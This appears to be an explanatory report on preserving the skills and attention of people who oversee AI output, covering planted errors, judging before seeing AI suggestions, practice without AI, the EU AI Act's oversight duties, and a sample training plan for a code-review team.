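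In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and others found that people became less willing to report a target when targets were rare, although they could still tell targets from clutter as well as before. Short sessions with many targets and full feedback corrected this, and the improvement carried over to periods when targets were rare again.

These results suggest that planted errors mainly counter inattention and a habit of approving everything. They may do little for someone who can no longer recognize an error. Employers should also count false alarms, because people who become readier to report errors may catch more of them without becoming more skilled.

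Planted errors can also reveal automation bias if the employer chooses errors the AI failed to flag, because a reviewer who relies on the AI's comments will miss them. The reviewer gets feedback at once, whether or not she catches the error.

The main risk of planted examples is that people learn to recognise them. An airport screener who has seen the same image of a knife fifty times may spot it instantly and still miss an unfamiliar weapon. Airports need a large library of images covering the full range of threats. Images also differ in difficulty, depending on the angle of the object, what lies on top of it and how cluttered the bag is, so a few results per person are not enough to compare screeners fairly.

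Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in the output of AI agents. Overseers who miss them would get a break, different work or more training. The paper calls a missed error direct evidence of degraded judgement, but a single miss is very weak evidence. A reviewer who normally catches half of all errors will miss three in a row one time in eight, even if their judgement hasn't declined.

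Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This could mean that a reviewer has stopped paying attention, that she has become faster, or that the AI has improved. Planted errors help distinguish between these explanations. Both methods amount to surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people may start working to improve their scores instead of their reviews.

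Planting errors in code is also risky, because an error that nobody catches could reach customers. The team needs software that blocks every planted error from release, even if the reviewer approves the code.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An overseer who records her own judgement before seeing the AI's answer cannot simply adopt that answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The record also shows what she thought before the AI influenced her.

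In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making people think about an AI's suggestions. They asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People still followed some wrong suggestions, and the designs were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

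An experiment with professionals had a less clear-cut result. In 2022 Fogliato and others asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They did not take longer.

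Rejecting the AI's answers more often helps only if its errors are common or harmful enough. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. If judging each case before seeing the AI's answer makes a doctor reject an additional 30% of the wrong answers and an additional 4% of the right ones, she avoids three mistakes but makes 3.6 new ones. Judging first could still be worthwhile if following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

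Code review avoids much of this conflict because a programmer can add her own findings to the AI's list instead of choosing between them. Developers in Tufano's experiment tended to look only where the AI had commented. Searching before she sees the AI's list should also keep the programmer from doing this, although the experiment did not include a group that worked in that order.

The evidence that judging first reduces deference is stronger than the evidence that it preserves skill. The results from learners who guessed their errors before hearing the outcome give some reason to think it preserves skill, but the fact-checking study that Trattner describes detected no lasting benefit from a similar design.

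Mitchell and colleagues also suggest lighter prompts. At an important decision, the software might display a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" or require the overseer to verify something before the agent continues. Answering such a question takes less time than making a full independent judgement, but a tired reviewer can answer without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues report no measurements of how many more errors people catch with these prompts.

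### Simulation, rotation and time without AI

Simulation lets people practise handling failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Gan and Gan cite a review by McGaghie and others, which found that medical simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Gan and Gan caution that a designed exercise may not cover the range of cases people meet in routine work.

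Predictable exercises may be the least useful. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General describes a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced emergencies that were either scripted, as they often are in airline training, or less predictable. The study concluded that what pilots practise in training may not carry over well to real flights. A software team could avoid this weakness by recreating a past failure without telling its programmers what kind of fault to expect, though someone would need to spend time preparing each exercise.

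Rotation mainly relieves tiredness. The European Union allows airport screeners to inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection* points out that little is known about how performance changes during a longer session, so this limit is partly a precaution. Moving people from one monitoring job to another may refresh their attention, but it gives them no practice at working without AI. To provide that practice, Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

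They also recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. This is the most direct protection against deskilling, but the Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether alternating between aided and unaided work is enough to prevent it.

Working without AI may also worsen results that day. Hospitals can avoid much of this harm with images that can be read twice, such as mammograms. The radiologist reads the image alone and records her findings, then sees the software's findings before making a final decision. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the radiologist gets practice and feedback.

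AI companies have been slow to turn this idea into policy. The engineers at Anthropic who sometimes worked without Claude did so by choice. In December 2025 the company said it was looking at how to support professional development and set best practices for work with AI, and expected to share more concrete plans in 2026.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

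When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, so employers should not rely on the original dates.

The Act does not specify how much practice overseers need or how often they must be tested. Gan and Gan point out that it also does not specify how people maintain their competence when AI does the routine work, or how an employer can establish that they could cope if an automated component failed. A hospital could appoint a fully competent radiologist and have her approve an AI's readings for five years without ever checking whether she can still read a scan alone. By contrast, the reactor rules set a minimum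 number of shifts, an annual test and a procedure for people who fall behind.

There are reasons not to copy those rules directly. The AI Act covers jobs as different as reading scans and screening job applicants, so no single number of hours would suit them all. A fixed quota might also lead employers to count hours and ignore what people learn, which is one reason to test how well overseers catch errors instead.

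Overseers also need different skills for different roles. Someone who is good at spotting an AI system's errors may still be unable to take over when it fails. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three roles: taking over from a failed system, detecting its errors, and working with it to achieve better results than either the person or the system could alone. They argue that employers must deliberately assign people to these roles and train them.

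Employers can also run short of one kind of overseer while having plenty of another. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a machine-learning conference where reviewers assess papers and area chairs help reach the final decisions. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by about 60% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs rose by only 32%, so each handled about 14 papers instead of 12. A company that counts only the total number of people checking its AI could miss a similar shortage.

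### A programme for a code-review team

Suppose eight programmers maintain a company's billing software. An AI agent writes most of the changes, a second AI reviews them, and a programmer approves each one. The team wants to keep its ability to find faults that both AIs miss.

Each programmer could follow the plan below. The review time comes from Tufano's experiment, in which developers took an average of 42 minutes to review a program without AI. The other times are assumptions.

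| Measure | Average time per week | Main purpose | What rests on evidence | What rests on analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write down findings on two changes a week before opening the AI's comments | 84 minutes | Reduce deference and narrow searching | Deciding first, waiting or having to ask made people follow less wrong advice; an AI's list narrowed developers' searches | That it preserves reviewing skill, as guessing first seemed to help people learning movements |
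| Review one change a week that contains a planted fault | 30 minutes, mostly to prepare the faults | Maintain attention and measure detection | People miss more targets in images when targets are rare | That the same holds for faults in code |
| Spend half a day every two weeks programming without AI | 2 hours | Prevent deskilling and never-skilling | Skills fade without practice; programmers learned less about a new library with AI | The amount of practice, since reactor and airline rules give no figure for programming |
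| Spend one day each quarter working without the AI reviewer, with no warning | 37 minutes | Prepare for taking over | Simulation with deliberate practice improves specific medical skills | That a surprise drill prepares programmers for a real failure |

The programme takes about four and a half hours a week, or 11% of a 40-hour week. The team loses less working time than that, because it still gets reviewed changes and finished code from many of those hours.

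The planted faults should include faults the team has missed before, faults that depend on distant parts of the program, and omissions, such as a missing check for double charges. The team should place them at random in both ordinary reviews and reviews where the programmer writes down her findings before seeing the AI's comments. If programmers catch the faults less often in ordinary reviews, they are probably relying too much on the AI's comments, and the team should do more reviews of the second kind. If they catch few of the faults in either kind, they need more practice.

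These results give a useful estimate for the team but only a rough one for each programmer. After a year, each programmer has reviewed about 50 planted faults. If she caught half of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. With the whole team's 400 faults, it falls to about five points. Managers should therefore not use the scores to judge individual programmers, who will then also have less reason to resent the test or look for ways around it. A colleague should check a sample of the objections programmers raise to find out whether the programmers are catching more faults or just objecting more often.

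The team also needs to know when its AI reviewer has stopped working. Gan and Gan note that code can compile normally even when an automated scanner has failed to analyse it. If the AI reviewer has not examined a change, the release system should hold that change back until the reviewer is working again or a programmer who has kept up her practice has checked it by hand.

New programmers have no skill to maintain yet, so they should do more of their early work without AI than experienced programmers do, and get frequent feedback from a senior colleague. The half-days can become less frequent for people who keep doing well without help.

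When a deadline approaches, the team is likely to drop the practice first. The manager could copy the reactor rules and record who has done it each quarter. A programmer who falls short would review changes with a colleague, and approve none alone, until she catches up.
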